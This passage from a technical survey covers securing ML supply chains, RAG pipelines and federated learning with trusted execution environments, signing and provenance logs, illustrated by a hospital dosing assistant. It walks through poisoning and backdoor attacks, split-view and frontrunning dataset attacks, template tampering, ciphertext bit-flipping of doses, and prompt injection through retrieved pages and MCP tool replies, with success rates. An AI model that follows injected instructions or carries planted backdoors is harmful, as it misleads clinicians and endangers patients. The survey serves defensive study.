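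For small models, attesting every answer separately adds between 40% and nearly 4,000% to the time for one query. Duddu and colleagues reduced this by attesting a signing key once and using it to sign each answer. Based on their timings, the remaining overhead is 17% to 117%, although the paper's table gives the ratios 0.17 and 1.17 under a percent sign. Zero-knowledge proofs, which can prove a computation without trusted hardware, take far longer. In an earlier experiment that the paper cites, a single pass over 262,144 records took 72 seconds for logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model.

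The regulator still has to trust the chip's maker and whoever confirms that the measured code computes the property correctly. No program can compute where a dataset came from, so Laminator relies on outside certifiers for that. A poisoned dataset can also have the required property. For example, the partner clinic could forge letters in which a fifth of the patients have weak kidneys, as required, but every dose is ten times too high.

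### Following a model through its life

A model usually passes through several organisations and many processing steps. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, connect the evidence from each step in a provenance chain. Simplified, the record for step i is

Aᵢ = Sign(h(inputs), h(outputs), sᵢ, h(Aᵢ₋₁)),

where sᵢ describes the software and hardware. Each record contains the hash of the one before it, so nobody can replace an early record without breaking the later ones. Starting from the weights on its server, the hospital could trace the fine-tuning run, the cleaning of the letters and the original download. Atlas keeps the records in a transparency log built as an append-only Merkle tree.

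The prototype runs the steps in TDX virtual machines and stores the records in a format that C2PA, an industry coalition, first developed for photographs and journalism. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* describes how to use the same format to detect tampering with datasets, software and models.

Spoczynski and colleagues tested Atlas by fine-tuning the older language model BERT and a model that reranks search results. Atlas increased training time by less than 8%, and storing earlier results cut verification time by up to half. They call these tests preliminary and give no detailed measurements. All three researchers work at Intel, which makes TDX.

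Atlas assumes that the transparency log and the verifiers are honest and that the hardware has no known vulnerabilities. It can detect when a cloud provider alters a dataset between two recorded steps. For material assembled before the first recorded step, the chain contains only the supplier's account of where it came from.

### Tying a test result to a model

Companies often publish benchmark scores that outsiders can't check because the model or the test questions are secret. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to verify scores while keeping both secret. The model's owner and the auditor each check a TEE's attestation, then the owner sends the TEE the encrypted weights and the auditor sends it the encrypted test. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox and signs the score together with the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. Later,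 a user can receive an answer with signed evidence that it came from the model with that score.

The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPU. The table compares it with the same compressed model on an ordinary CPU with the same number of cores, and with the uncompressed model on a GPU.

| | Enclave | Ordinary CPU | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
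| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The enclave therefore cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 compares the GPU with the ordinary CPU, not with the enclave. Most of the enclave's cost comes from running a language model without a GPU, so it is a poor guide to costs on current hardware. Schnabl and colleagues expected a confidential GPU to cost about five times as much as the ordinary GPU, and the later measurements on H100 and B200 chips suggest that even this estimate was too high.

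Users must trust Amazon as the hardware maker. Running the audit on several vendors' TEEs would let them choose which vendor's report to trust, but a flaw in any one of those TEEs could then leak the weights or the questions. Users must also trust the auditor's choice of test. Running ToxiGen on PoisonGPT in an attested enclave could have produced a genuine certificate for a score almost identical to the original model's.

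### What publishers sign today

Model signing is simpler and needs no TEE. The publisher hashes the files and signs the hashes, and the user hashes the files again and checks the signature. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) describes the signing format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. In this format, the signature covers the hash of every file in a model's directory. NVIDIA uses this format to sign the models in its NGC catalogue.

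Publishers can sign with a long-lived key or use Sigstore, a service that replaces such keys. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) explains that the publisher logs in with an existing account, receives a short-lived certificate and signs the file, and a public log records the signature. The log shows who signed the file but not which site distributed it. The makers of PoisonGPT could have produced a valid signature for their model as "EleuterAI". A user's software therefore has to check for a particular signer, because a valid signature from an unknown signer proves very little.

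Hashing accounts for most of the computation, so *Sentry* (2025) focuses on making it faster for large models and datasets. Getting people to check signatures may be harder. *Cold-Start Model Delivery* reported in July 2026 that signature checks on the servers that download models were still manual, although Red Hat ships a tool that can check a signature before a server starts.

Signatures also don't protect files that the publisher did not sign. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) presents an attack on releases in which only some files, such as the weights, are signed. The templates that wrap a user's question before the model reads it are often unsigned, so an attacker can alter a template to change the model's behaviour while the weights still pass the check. Signing the whole release and verifying it when the model runs prevents this attack.

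Another gap arises when someone quantises a model, storing its weights with fewer digits so that it fits on cheaper hardware. Every quantised file has a new hash, so the publisher's original signature no longer covers what users run. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) calls this a "verifiability gap". Schnabl and colleagues close it by quantising the model inside a TEE, which signs the hashes of both versions. A single-author internet draft by Sharif, which is not a standard, proposes signatures for training data, both versions of the weights and individual outputs.

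An ordinary model signature also provides no evidence about the training data. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) finds that current approaches lack an efficient way to bind such evidence to the finished model. Laminator and Atlas offer designs for this, but their evaluations cover only small models.

### Two web-scale attacks against a hash

Carlini and colleagues' split-view and frontrunning attacks show that the protection a hash gives depends on when the curator takes it. In split-view poisoning, the curator sees a harmless image x, but an attacker later buys the expired domain that hosted it and can then serve a different image. If the curator published H(x) with the image's address, the user's software can hash the downloaded image x′ and discard it unless H(x′) = H(x).

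Replacing even a tiny fraction of a dataset's images can compromise a model trained on it. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of LAION-400M, in their own copy and trained an image model on it. The model gave a chosen image the attacker's label in 60% of trials. In a second experiment, replacing the same number of images made a safety filter flag a chosen harmless picture as obscene more than 90% of the time.

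The curator has to compute each image's hash when first collecting the image. COYO-700M took nearly a year to assemble, and by the day of its release, an attacker could control 0.1% of its images by buying domains for less than $1,000. Hashes computed that day would have certified any images that an attacker had substituted after buying the domains earlier.

Checking exact hashes also rejects many files with harmless changes, such as resizing or a new file format. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original files, so strict checking would have discarded the other 1.8 million. A perceptual hash, which stays the same when an image changes slightly, would keep more of them, but an attacker can design a poisoned image with the same hash.

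In frontrunning, the attacker inserts false text before the hash is computed. If Wikipedia publishes a snapshot with a hash, every user downloads the file that Wikipedia produced and the hash matches, even though the file contains the attacker's edit. An attested training run would record the same hash.

The timing is easier to predict than it sounds. Wikipedia started its English snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month and copied the articles in the same order each time. An attacker could estimate when the snapshot would reach an article by adding the article's delay in the previous snapshot to the new start time:

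tᵢ ≈ t₀ + (tᵢ,prev − t₀,prev).

Most of these predictions were within about 30 minutes of the researchers' best estimate of the true time. About 32% of the corrections they studied took more than an hour, long enough for many false edits to survive.

Defences against frontrunning change the snapshot schedule or add human review. If Wikipedia copied articles in random order over 24 hours and volunteers needed 2.5 hours to correct an edit, a single malicious edit would miss the snapshot about 90% of the time. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply corrections from trusted moderators before publishing it. Carlini and colleagues estimate that extending the review window from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. Neither measure helps much with bad edits that no moderator notices, which are more likely on obscure pages and in languages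 with few volunteers.

In response, maintainers had published SHA-256 hashes of the images in six datasets by the paper's 2024 revision: Conceptual Captions 3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the most popular download tool. This matters because most download scripts for two older face datasets ignored the hashes that had long been published with them. Three large datasets released after the researchers first published the attack still had no hashes. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the frontrunning problem, but the paper reports no change to Wikimedia's snapshots.

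### Whether traceability deters poisoning

Binding prevents anyone from substituting data or weights unnoticed after they are hashed, provided that users check the hash. It also records who supplied which files, so blame can be traced. Whoever curated the content must still judge whether it deserved approval.

One objection is that this undersells traceability, because people who expect to be caught may not attack. The argument works if the probability of being identified, p, times the resulting loss, L, exceeds the attacker's gain, G:

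pL > G.

Both p and L are high for the partner clinic because it has signed its letters, has a contract with the hospital, and could face prosecution. A clinic that might otherwise submit careless or invented records therefore has good reason to check them.

A signature helps only after someone notices the harm and traces it to particular records. A backdoor may have no visible effect until its trigger appears, and the hospital must then work out which partner's data caused it. It may only be able to narrow the source to several possible partners.

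A provenance record deters anonymous contributors much less. An attacker can edit Wikipedia from a throwaway account or buy an expired domain under a false name. The record would correctly identify the account or domain, and the hospital could use it to remove everything else from that source and find the models trained on its data. That would limit the damage, but the attacker would lose only an account or a few dollars and could start again.

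Carlini and colleagues suggest that users could instead accept a web image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different sites. An attacker would then have to control more sites, which makes the attack harder without requiring anyone to identify themselves. The hospital could be stricter with its dosing guidelines and accept only pages signed by publishers it knows. It would lose useful pages from smaller sites, and an attacker with a stolen login could still publish a false dose under a trusted publisher's name.

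## Protecting retrieval systems inside trusted execution environments

The hospital could run its whole assistant in one confidential virtual machine with a confidential GPU. The assistant has eight components: the connectors that fetch documents, the parser that extracts their text, the embedding model, the vector index, the search program, the reranker, the code that assembles the prompt, and the language model. Moving each one into the TEE adds a different amount of overhead and stops different attacks.

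### From the connector to the index

A connector copies documents from a source such as a website or a shared folder. If it runs outside the TEE, a cloud administrator can alter a document in transit, and the assistant will index the altered version as the original. If it runs inside, the encrypted web connection also ends inside the TEE, so the host can only delay or block the page, though the connector will still fetch a false page from a false website.

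The parser is riskier to move because it opens PDFs and web pages written by strangers, and an attacker can sometimes craft a file that exploits a bug and takes over the parser. If the parser shares a virtual machine with the disk key and the patients' records, the attacker is then inside the boundary that protects them. The hospital should still run the parser in a TEE so that the host can't change the extracted text, but it should keep the parser away from the keys and records, for example in a separate confidential virtual machine.

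A host that could alter the embedding model's vectors could hide the correct dose from every search without touching the text. The vectors also need to stay secret. *Privacy in LLMs*, an article from the blockchain company ChainSafe, warns that researchers have turned embeddings back into much of the original text.

An enclave may slow down loading documents more than searching them. *Polars inside Intel SGX2 Enclaves* (2026) measured a data-analysis program, not a RAG system, and found that queries took 1.43 to 1.52 times as long as usual in an enclave, while loading the tables took 2.27 to 4.07 times as long. If the hospital's pipeline behaves similarly, the nightly update will slow down more than the nurses' searches.

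*MemTrust* (2026) found that searches of an HNSW index took 15–20% longer in a confidential virtual machine. HNSW is a common type of index that links each vector to its near neighbours so that a search can move from one to the next. If searching takes 20 milliseconds of a three-second answer, the slowdown adds at most 4 milliseconds. Attestation added 150 to 250 milliseconds, but only when a connection opened.

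### What the host learns from a search

The vectors for a million documents, with ten chunks per document and 1,024 four-byte numbers per vector, take up about 41 gigabytes. That fits in the private memory of a large confidential virtual machine. A much bigger collection has to go on the host's disk, where encryption hides the contents but the host still sees which blocks the retrieval system reads. In a hospital, for example, a host administrator who works out which blocks hold the HIV guidelines can tell when a nurse asks about HIV.

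According to ChainSafe, an attacker who observes this access pattern over many queries may be able to reconstruct the database, and hiding the pattern by scanning every record increases search time from milliseconds to seconds for a million documents. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) finds that the alternative, searching encrypted vectors without a TEE, still requires a lot of computation.

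*Opal* (Kaviani, Ozdarendeli and colleagues, 2026) combines TEEs with oblivious RAM, which makes all disk accesses look alike. Each access reads and writes a fixed number of encrypted blocks, whichever block the program needs. Opal stores a personal assistant's emails, messages and meeting notes this way. It keeps a small map of people, sources and dates inside the TEE and uses it to narrow each search before going to disk. It then makes the same number of disk accesses for every query. On synthetic data, with TDX and B200 chips, Opal answered a query in 2.32 seconds and added an item in 0.94 seconds.

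Opal also comes with a security proof. An attacker who controls everything outside the TEEs chooses two collections of equal size, Opal loads one of them, and the attacker watches it work. The theorem states that

Pr[attacker guesses which collection] ≤ 1/2 + negl(λ), and

Pr[undetected incorrect execution] ≤ negl(λ),

where negl(λ) becomes negligible as the security parameter λ, roughly the key length, grows. The proof assumes that nobody has broken into the TEEs. "Incorrect" means any result other than the one Opal's ordinary algorithm would give on the same data. If the data include a hostile email that matches the question, retrieving it counts as correct execution.

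### From retrieved passages to an answer

The host could push the right passage far down the ranking by changing the reranker's scores. Assembling the prompt takes almost no compute because the code only joins pieces of text, but anyone who controls this step controls the language model's entire input.

The language model accounts for most of the overhead. *EnclaveX* measured Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and found a 63% overhead in tokens per second with small batches and 35% with larger ones. In another test, the overhead fell from 38% to 11% as the prompts grew longer, because the GPU spent more time computing per transfer. The hospital's long guideline passages would therefore reduce the overhead on a single GPU, though probably not on several.

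The table assumes that all eight components run in TEEs that work as designed.

| Component | Cloud administrator | Outside contributor |
|---|---|---|
| Connectors | Can block a page but not alter it | Gets a false page delivered intact |
| Parser | Cannot alter the extracted text | Can hide instructions in a file, or exploit a bug with one |
| Embedding model | Cannot read or swap vectors | Can write text whose vector lies close to a likely question |
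| Vector index | Cannot edit entries, or restore old ones if a counter protects them | Keeps a hostile entry safely stored |
| Search | Cannot change the results, but may see which disk blocks it reads | Can get a hostile passage into the top results |
| Reranker | Cannot reorder passages | Can write a passage that looks highly relevant |
| Prompt assembly | Cannot add or drop passages | Gets the hostile passage placed beside the question |
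| Language model | Cannot read the prompt or alter the answer | May get the false dose repeated or the hidden instruction followed |

If the hospital protected the model but kept the index on an ordinary server, the administrator could edit the dose in the index, and the protected model would repeat the altered dose.

### What the published designs prove

Most published designs aim at secrecy. Yaluhin (2026), in *SoK*, compares five ways of hiding prompts and documents from a cloud operator: cryptographic computation, TEEs, fixed scrambling, random noise, and mixtures of TEEs with scrambling. He finds that none does well on more than two of three criteria (performance, usefulness and fit with the threat model), and that no design keeps a pipeline confidential from query to answer. Opal, which appeared about three months earlier, seems to come close because it runs both search and answering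 in TEEs. But it treats side channels inside the TEE, such as timing leaks, as out of scope, and Yaluhin criticises every scheme he surveyed for ignoring them.

EncChain (Fu, Sha and colleagues, 2024), a demonstration system from Alibaba Cloud, is a typical example. It runs the search and the language model in a TDX virtual machine, while another company's application handles only encrypted text. The owner of each document collection signs permissions that determine who may query it. Fu and colleagues measured only speed, and found that answers took 0.3–1.5% longer. Their threat model covers unauthorised access and leaks, and they neither test nor claim a defence against poisoning. Their design also lets the outside application construct the prompt, so a dishonest developer could apparently leave out the pharmacy committee's guideline or add an instruction, even without being able to read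 the guideline.

*Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhou, Feng and Yang, 2025) describes SAG, a system that protects against tampering but does not stop poisoning, despite the paper's claim that it does. SAG encrypts each user's private chunks and vectors before storing them. For each public entry, it stores a check value computed with a secret key, so it can detect later changes. But if the administrator accepts a false guideline, SAG gives it a valid check value too.

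In their proofs for SAG, Zhou and colleagues assume that a TEE protects the keys and that the attacker can reach only stored data. Under those conditions, they argue that the encrypted chunks don't reveal their contents and that a stolen key doesn't expose earlier chunks. Their integrity proof is weaker than it sounds because SAG's check doesn't detect edits to the encrypted text. SAG stores a hash of the decryption key with each private chunk and checks it before decrypting, but editing the encrypted text changes neither the key nor its hash.

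The encryption method, AES-CBC, doesn't detect such edits either. Flipping one bit of the encrypted text scrambles the 16-byte block that contains it and flips the same bit in the next block. "1" and "9" differ by a single bit, so an administrator who knew the position of a dose could change 1 mg to 9 mg and garble only the preceding 16-byte block. An authentication tag on each private chunk would prevent this.

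In the poisoning experiments, eight attacks, including PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG, score zero against SAG on four datasets. But SAG also scores zero for recall, which the paper defines as the share of poisoned samples the defence detects. Taken literally, this means SAG detected none. Zhou and colleagues read the zeros as evidence that the system retrieved no hostile text, and they credit its "retrieval and filtering pipeline". But SAG checks identities and stored data, not what a document says. Perhaps the simulated attackers could not write to the protected collection, in which case the experiments tested access control.

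SAG would also be slow on a large collection. In its stronger version, each chunk contains the key to the next, so the system has to decrypt them in order. The timing tests went up to only ten chunks and imply about half a millisecond for each additional chunk. At that rate, decrypting a million chunks would take about eight minutes.

### A collection that changes every day

For a training set, the hospital can approve one Merkle root and check all the data against it. But the assistant's collection gets a new root whenever someone adds, corrects or removes a page. The pharmacy committee, ward managers and a web crawler may all write to it, so a list of expected roots would be out of date within hours.

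The hospital can instead attest the program that makes the changes. Suppose this ingestion service runs in a TEE and holds a list W of who may write to each collection. When an author submits an update u to version v of a page, the service applies a rule:

accept u ⇔ (signature valid) ∧ author ∈ W(collection) ∧ (new version = v + 1) ∧ (required approvals present).

It then updates the index from root Rᵢ₋₁ to root Rᵢ and adds an entry to a log:

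Lᵢ = Sign(i, action, author, h(document), Rᵢ₋₁, Rᵢ, h(Lᵢ₋₁)).

An auditor who trusts the measured program can start from an approved root and follow the log to the current root. The version number stops anyone from resubmitting February's page after the March correction. Like the stored index, the log still needs an external counter to protect against rollback.

徐, 塚田 and colleagues (2025) describe a similar design from the Japanese telecommunications company NTT in *TEEを活用した安全な RAGデータベース作成・管理方式* (a scheme for building and managing a RAG database securely with a TEE). They consider a company that lets an outside vendor run AI on its confidential documents. The vendor has to tune the database by replacing the embedding model, rebuilding the index or reloading data, and each task gives it a chance to read or alter data. Replacing the embedding model, for example, changes every vector even though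 the documents stay the same, so the company cannot detect tampering by comparing old and new hashes.

In the NTT design, a program in the TEE loads documents only with an administrator's approval. The vendor can tune the database only through a restricted interface, which rejects other requests. Each operation leaves a signed record of the time, the target and the person responsible, and outside auditors receive attestation reports. 徐 and colleagues claim that this prevents contractors and third parties from inserting unauthorised data. The claim is plausible for people without write access, but it is based only on the design, because 徐 and colleagues leave the prototype and performance tests to future work.

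Entries in an append-only log can't be deleted, so the service should log only a hash of each document, with a secret random number mixed in, and encrypt each document with its own key. To delete a patient's letter, the service removes its chunks and vectors, records the deletion and destroys the key. Any encrypted copies the host has kept can no longer be decrypted. This doesn't remove the letter's contents from printed answers or from a model that the hospital has already fine-tuned on it.

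### Where write control fails

A valid signature shows that someone used an author's key, but that person may have stolen it. Suppose 300 staff can write to the collection, and an attacker has a 1% chance each year of taking over any given account. The chance of at least one takeover in a year is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. If only six pharmacists can write dosing pages, the chance falls to about 6%. If each dosing page also needs a second pharmacist's approval, the attacker needs two of the six accounts, and the chance falls to about 0.15%. These figures assume the takeovers are independent, which would be wrong if one fraudulent email fooled all the pharmacists.

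An honest author can do the same damage. A pharmacist in a hurry might copy a table from the fake medical society's website into a new guideline and sign it, and a colleague might approve it after a glance. The service would accept the page and correctly record both their names in its log. The service could require a source for every dose and hold back pages that cite an unfamiliar website, but a person would still have to judge the source.

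The hospital can also restrict which documents the assistant retrieves for a question. EncChain's permissions are meant to keep documents secret, but they could also limit dose questions to the committee's own collection. A false page from the crawler could then never enter the prompt for those questions. The assistant would be unable to answer dose questions about drugs the committee had not covered, which is probably the right result.

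ChainSafe describes a method that predicts the next word of the answer with and without a marked passage, then blends the two predictions until the passage shifts the result by less than a fixed threshold. The method mainly prevents leaks, but ChainSafe adds that it also limits how far a poisoned document can steer the answer. It would limit the committee's page just as much, even when the committee lowers a dose and the hospital wants that one page to change the answer completely.

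### Memory and tools outside the boundary

The hospital could turn its assistant into an agent that remembers earlier conversations, looks up laboratory results and queries an outside database of drug interactions. Forough and colleagues sketch a single agent whose model, credentials, local memory and tool-policy checks sit inside one TEE. External storage and tools remain outside the TEE or are only partly covered by it.

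*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono et al., 2025) describes Omega, a system that runs many agents in one confidential virtual machine. Starting a separate machine took about 18 seconds, which is too slow for agents that start and stop often. Omega uses AMD's privilege levels to divide the virtual machine into layers. Agents run in the least privileged layer and have no direct network access. Every tool call passes through a more privileged program, which checks the call against a written policy and records it in a tamper-evident log.

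Omega keeps long-term memory on the host's disk with authenticated encryption and a trusted counter, so the host can't edit an entry or restore an old one without being detected. After each task, the user gets a report that covers the model, the agent's code, the policy, the input and the result. To produce these reports quickly, Omega measures the stable components once and reuses the measurements.

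The policy can stop some injected instructions. If the hospital allows only the laboratory lookup and the interaction database, a hostile page can't make the agent send an email. But a policy that only lists permitted tools would still let the agent leak a patient's name in a query to the outside database. The page could also cause the agent to save a false dose in its memory, where Omega would protect the error from alteration.

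Bodea and colleagues report that Omega's policies block a range of attacks in MCPSecBench, a security benchmark for agents that use tools. They assume that a component behaves as expected once Omega has measured and accepted it, and they exclude physical and side-channel attacks.

The agent also needs a way to check which tools it is calling. Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for a server to list its tools and for an agent to call them. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) points out that the obvious set-up accepts any list the server sends and offers every tool on it to the model, perhaps including one that deletes every message. The paper proposes checking servers and their tools before the model can reach them.

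Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Breaking the Protocol*, propose an extension called AttestMCP. An authority, such as the company behind the agent software, issues each server a certificate for the capabilities it may use, and every message carries a check value tied to that server. The user must approve any flow of data from one server to another. Despite its name, AttestMCP doesn't use a TEE. The researchers ran 847 attack scenarios on three models that developers have since replaced. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

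| Attack | Tools without MCP | MCP | AttestMCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in retrieved content | 31.2% | 47.8% | 18.4% |
| Manipulated tool replies | 28.4% | 52.1% | 14.2% |
| One server influencing calls to another | 19.7% | 61.3% | 8.7% |
| Server sending its own prompts to the model | – | 67.2% | 11.3% |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% | 12.4% |

The extra checks took a median of 8.3 milliseconds per message, or 2.4 once the software had stored the certificate. Certificates alone can't easily explain the drop in the first row, because a legitimate server can send hostile content with a valid check value. Maloyan and Namiot acknowledge this limit and attribute most of the remaining successful attacks to it. They did not test attackers who adapt to AttestMCP.

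The 8.7% in the third row also needs caution. In a separate test, the researchers got the same figure by forbidding all data flow between servers, which cut the agent's task completion from 94.2% to 61.8%. When users could approve each flow, which is AttestMCP's default, the agent completed 87.4% of its tasks, but 31.7% of the attacks succeeded. Even that result assumes users read each request carefully, and a nurse who sees the same request forty times in a shift will probably start clicking "Allow" without reading it.

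## Training on data that nobody may inspect

Staff can read a suspicious page in the assistant's index, but they can't read another hospital's patient records. Suppose the hospital group and four other hospitals want to train a model that suggests a dose of blood thinner from a patient's age, weight and kidney function. None of them has enough patients with weak kidneys to do it alone, and privacy law stops them from simply exchanging records.

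In federated learning, each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own machines and sends only the change in the weights, called an update, to a central server. This server, the aggregator, combines the updates and sends out the new model for another round. Updates can reveal something about the records used in training, so designers often hide the updates too. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) describes how an enclave can add up the updates and release only the total. Instead of using federated learning, the hospitals can upload encrypted records to one TEE, which decrypts them and trains on all of them together.

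The same secrecy hides poisoned records. Gu, Jamjoom and colleagues (2018), in *Reaching Data Confidentiality and Model Accountability on the CalTrain*, call it a paradox of collaborative learning that hiding each partner's data more securely makes it harder to tell whose data made the model go wrong. *Federated learning, ethics, and the double black box problem in medical AI* (2025) calls the problem "federation opacity" and argues that it makes medical models particularly vulnerable to poisoning.

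### Altered training and false records

A dishonest hospital could alter the training program, replace the update that the program produced, or run the agreed program on false records. Attestation can expose altered training, but it cannot show whether the records are true.

*Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tests Sentinel, a defence against altered training. A recorder inside a TEE on each device logs the training program's path through its code and how it uses the data, weights and gradients. The device signs the log together with the update and a fresh nonce from the server. The server discards any update whose log looks wrong.

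In the experiments, 100 clients trained image classifiers. The attackers tried to plant a backdoor by redirecting the program to malicious code or replacing the finished update. The table gives the range of success rates across eight settings.

| Defence | How the server combines updates | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|
| None | Plain average | 8–71% |
| Krum | Keeps the update closest to its neighbours | 98–100% |
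| Median | Takes the middle value for each weight | 44–93% |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the extreme values, then averages | 36–80% |
| FLTrust | Weighs updates by their similarity to one from trusted data | 0–50% |
| Sentinel | Averages the updates whose logs pass | 0% |

Sentinel's result is close to what its design guarantees, since the server threw away the altered updates. The poor results for the statistical defences need more caution. The attacks were variants of ones aimed at Krum, which may be why Krum did far worse than no defence, and the paper doesn't state how many of the 100 clients were hostile. Sentinel made training 9–20% slower on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer.

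Zhang and colleagues also present Sentinel as a defence against data poisoning. It does protect against malware that changes the data during training, because it makes the loaded dataset read-only. But if a hospital forges its records before the program loads them, the log will look normal.

A participant can poison a medical model very effectively. *Secure yet fragile* reports that backdoors in federated models for medical images succeeded up to 100% of the time when the server took a plain average of the updates. Other ways of combining the updates gave mixed results, and one blocked the backdoor completely on one dataset but remained highly vulnerable on another.

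### Confidential federated learning

Sentinel attests only the clients. *Trustworthy AI using Confidential Federated Learning* (Guo, Pietzuch and colleagues, *ACM Queue*) proposes running both the training and the aggregation in attested TEEs. Each hospital keeps its records on its own premises or in its own cloud account, and its administrators can't change the training program or read the model. The aggregator's administrators can't read individual updates.

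The hospitals and the aggregator attest to each other whenever they connect. If the aggregator's measurement included the hospitals' expected hashes, and each hospital's measurement included the aggregator's, the hashes would depend on each other and nobody could calculate any of them first. Guo and colleagues avoid this by leaving each hospital's list of expected values out of that hospital's own measurement. A hospital can still check which clients the aggregator will accept before entrusting it with anything.

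Before training starts, each hospital also commits to its dataset by publishing the dataset's Merkle root, and the TEE checks the data against that root as it reads. This stops a hospital from changing its data during training, for example by studying an intermediate model and writing records to exploit it. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that it does not stop a hospital from providing bad data, but an attacker has to choose false records in advance that will work whatever the other four hospitals contribute. Souly and colleagues would have met this restriction when they planted backdoors with 250 documents, because they prepared those documents before training began.

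The prototype uses NVFlare, NVIDIA's federated learning software, on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Protecting the computation and checking the dataset reduced training throughput by 5% on a small image task. Reading files in sequence became up to 40% slower, but training spends most of its time on arithmetic. Guo and colleagues describe these as initial results that need testing on larger workloads. Their design puts the attestation report inside the TLS certificate, an arrangement that Sardar's team later found vulnerable to relay attacks.

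The aggregator's host can't alter updates, but it can still interfere by withholding them. *DIST-FL* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) showed that excluding clients with pictures of trucks produced a model that recognised trucks poorly. In the hospitals' case, the host could drop every update from the kidney specialists. The paper also describes how a host could restart a Krum-based aggregator from an earlier state, leave out one update, and compare the two results to expose what individual clients sent.

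The proposed solution, DIST-FL, spreads the work over several enclaves, which keep a shared append-only record and check with one another for missing updates. Tests of DIST-FL used 50 cloud machines and up to 3,400 clients. Five hospitals could use a simpler method and prevent the measured aggregator from finishing a round until all five updates arrive. A network failure at one hospital would then halt the training, which is inconvenient but much safer than training without its patients' data.

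### Citadel++ and secret training code

Confidential federated learning lets every partner examine the training program. Partners may be unable to do so if a company supplies the model and treats its design as a trade secret. *Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning* (Chen, Dethise and colleagues, 2024) describes Citadel++, which hides the company's code from partners such as hospitals, and the hospitals' records from the company.

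Each party encrypts what it owns and uploads it to ordinary cloud storage. It gives the decryption key to a key service in a TEE, along with the settings all parties agreed on for the training session. The key service attests the training machines and releases the keys only if the machines are running the right Citadel++ software with those settings. It then deletes its copies of the keys so the company can't quietly run a second session on the same records.

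Since the hospitals can't read the company's code, Citadel++ has to assume that the code may try to steal patients' data. It runs the code in a sandbox with no outside network access and a fresh file system for each step. The code's only output is a gradient, which Citadel++ disguises before it leaves. If hospital i produces gradient gᵢ, the system adds a random mask mᵢ. The masks nearly cancel when added together and leave only a little noise ξ:

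Σ(gᵢ + mᵢ) = Σgᵢ + ξ.

The company's code can use the total to update the model, but each masked gradient looks random. The masking protects the patients, but it also defeats any later check that compares the hospitals' gradients, because a malicious gradient looks as random as any other.

To protect privacy, Citadel++ shrinks any record's gradient that is longer than a limit C, which also limits how much damage a single record can do. In one training step, k false records can shift the sum of the gradients by at most kC, so the limit wouldn't matter much with enough false records. Chen and colleagues did not test whether it helps against poisoning.

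Citadel++ relies on checks inside a TEE for data quality and cites PraaS, an earlier system by three of the same researchers that uses SGX to prove properties of datasets. As with Laminator, false records could still pass such checks, and the Citadel++ evaluation includes no poisoning attack.

The evaluation shows that this much secrecy is practical. Citadel++ ran about as fast as ordinary federated learning with similar privacy noise, and up to 543 times as fast as Pencil, a system that relies on cryptography instead of TEEs. The sandbox added 3.6% to the time needed to fine-tune a language model and 44.3% for a tiny image model, where starting the sandbox and feeding it data took up more of the total.

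### CalTrain and the search for a bad record

The systems described so far are designed to control what enters the model. CalTrain, which Gu and colleagues built at IBM, also helps users find which training records were responsible after the model makes a mistake.

Participants upload their encrypted training data to a server and send their keys to an SGX enclave there. The enclave checks that each batch came from a registered participant and discards anything else. After training, a second enclave passes every example through the finished model and takes the values from the layer just before the final output. These values form the example's fingerprint, a list of numbers that describes the features the model found in it. For each example, CalTrain stores

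Ω = [F, Y, S, H],

where F is the fingerprint, Y the label, S the participant who supplied the example and H its hash.

Suppose the hospitals' model sorts patients into dose bands, and a doctor notices that it has put a frail patient with weak kidneys in the highest band. The doctor submits the patient's fingerprint, and CalTrain searches the training records in that band for the ones with the closest fingerprints. If most of them came from hospital D, the partners ask D to hand over those few records, while the others stay secret. The hashes show whether the records D hands over are the same ones it submitted for training.

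Gu and colleagues tested this on a published attack that made a face-recognition model identify anyone as the actor A.J. Buckley if a small pattern appeared in the corner of the picture. When they submitted a picture of the director Ridley Scott with the pattern, the nine closest training images were all poisoned. For the actress Eleanor Tomlinson, the nine closest included poisoned images and also three women's faces that somebody had mislabelled as Buckley, apparently by accident.

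A close match suggests where to look, but it doesn't prove that a record caused the error. The method also works only after someone notices the wrong answer, and it depends on the suspected hospital's cooperation, although a refusal would itself be informative. It is less clear how the method would work for a chatbot, whose answer comes from thousands of small predictions instead of one label.

The CalTrain prototype ran only the first layers of the model inside an enclave, because enclaves in 2018 had little memory and no access to a GPU. Training took 8.1% longer with the recommended split. This design hid the training images but left the later layers exposed to changes by the host. Gu and colleagues also did not implement remote attestation and assumed it had already succeeded. Today, a confidential GPU could run the whole model inside the protected boundary.

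### What a program can check without showing anyone

A program in the TEE can check the hidden records even though people can't look at them. The hospitals can agree on a set of checks, include them in the measured software, and reject any dataset that fails.

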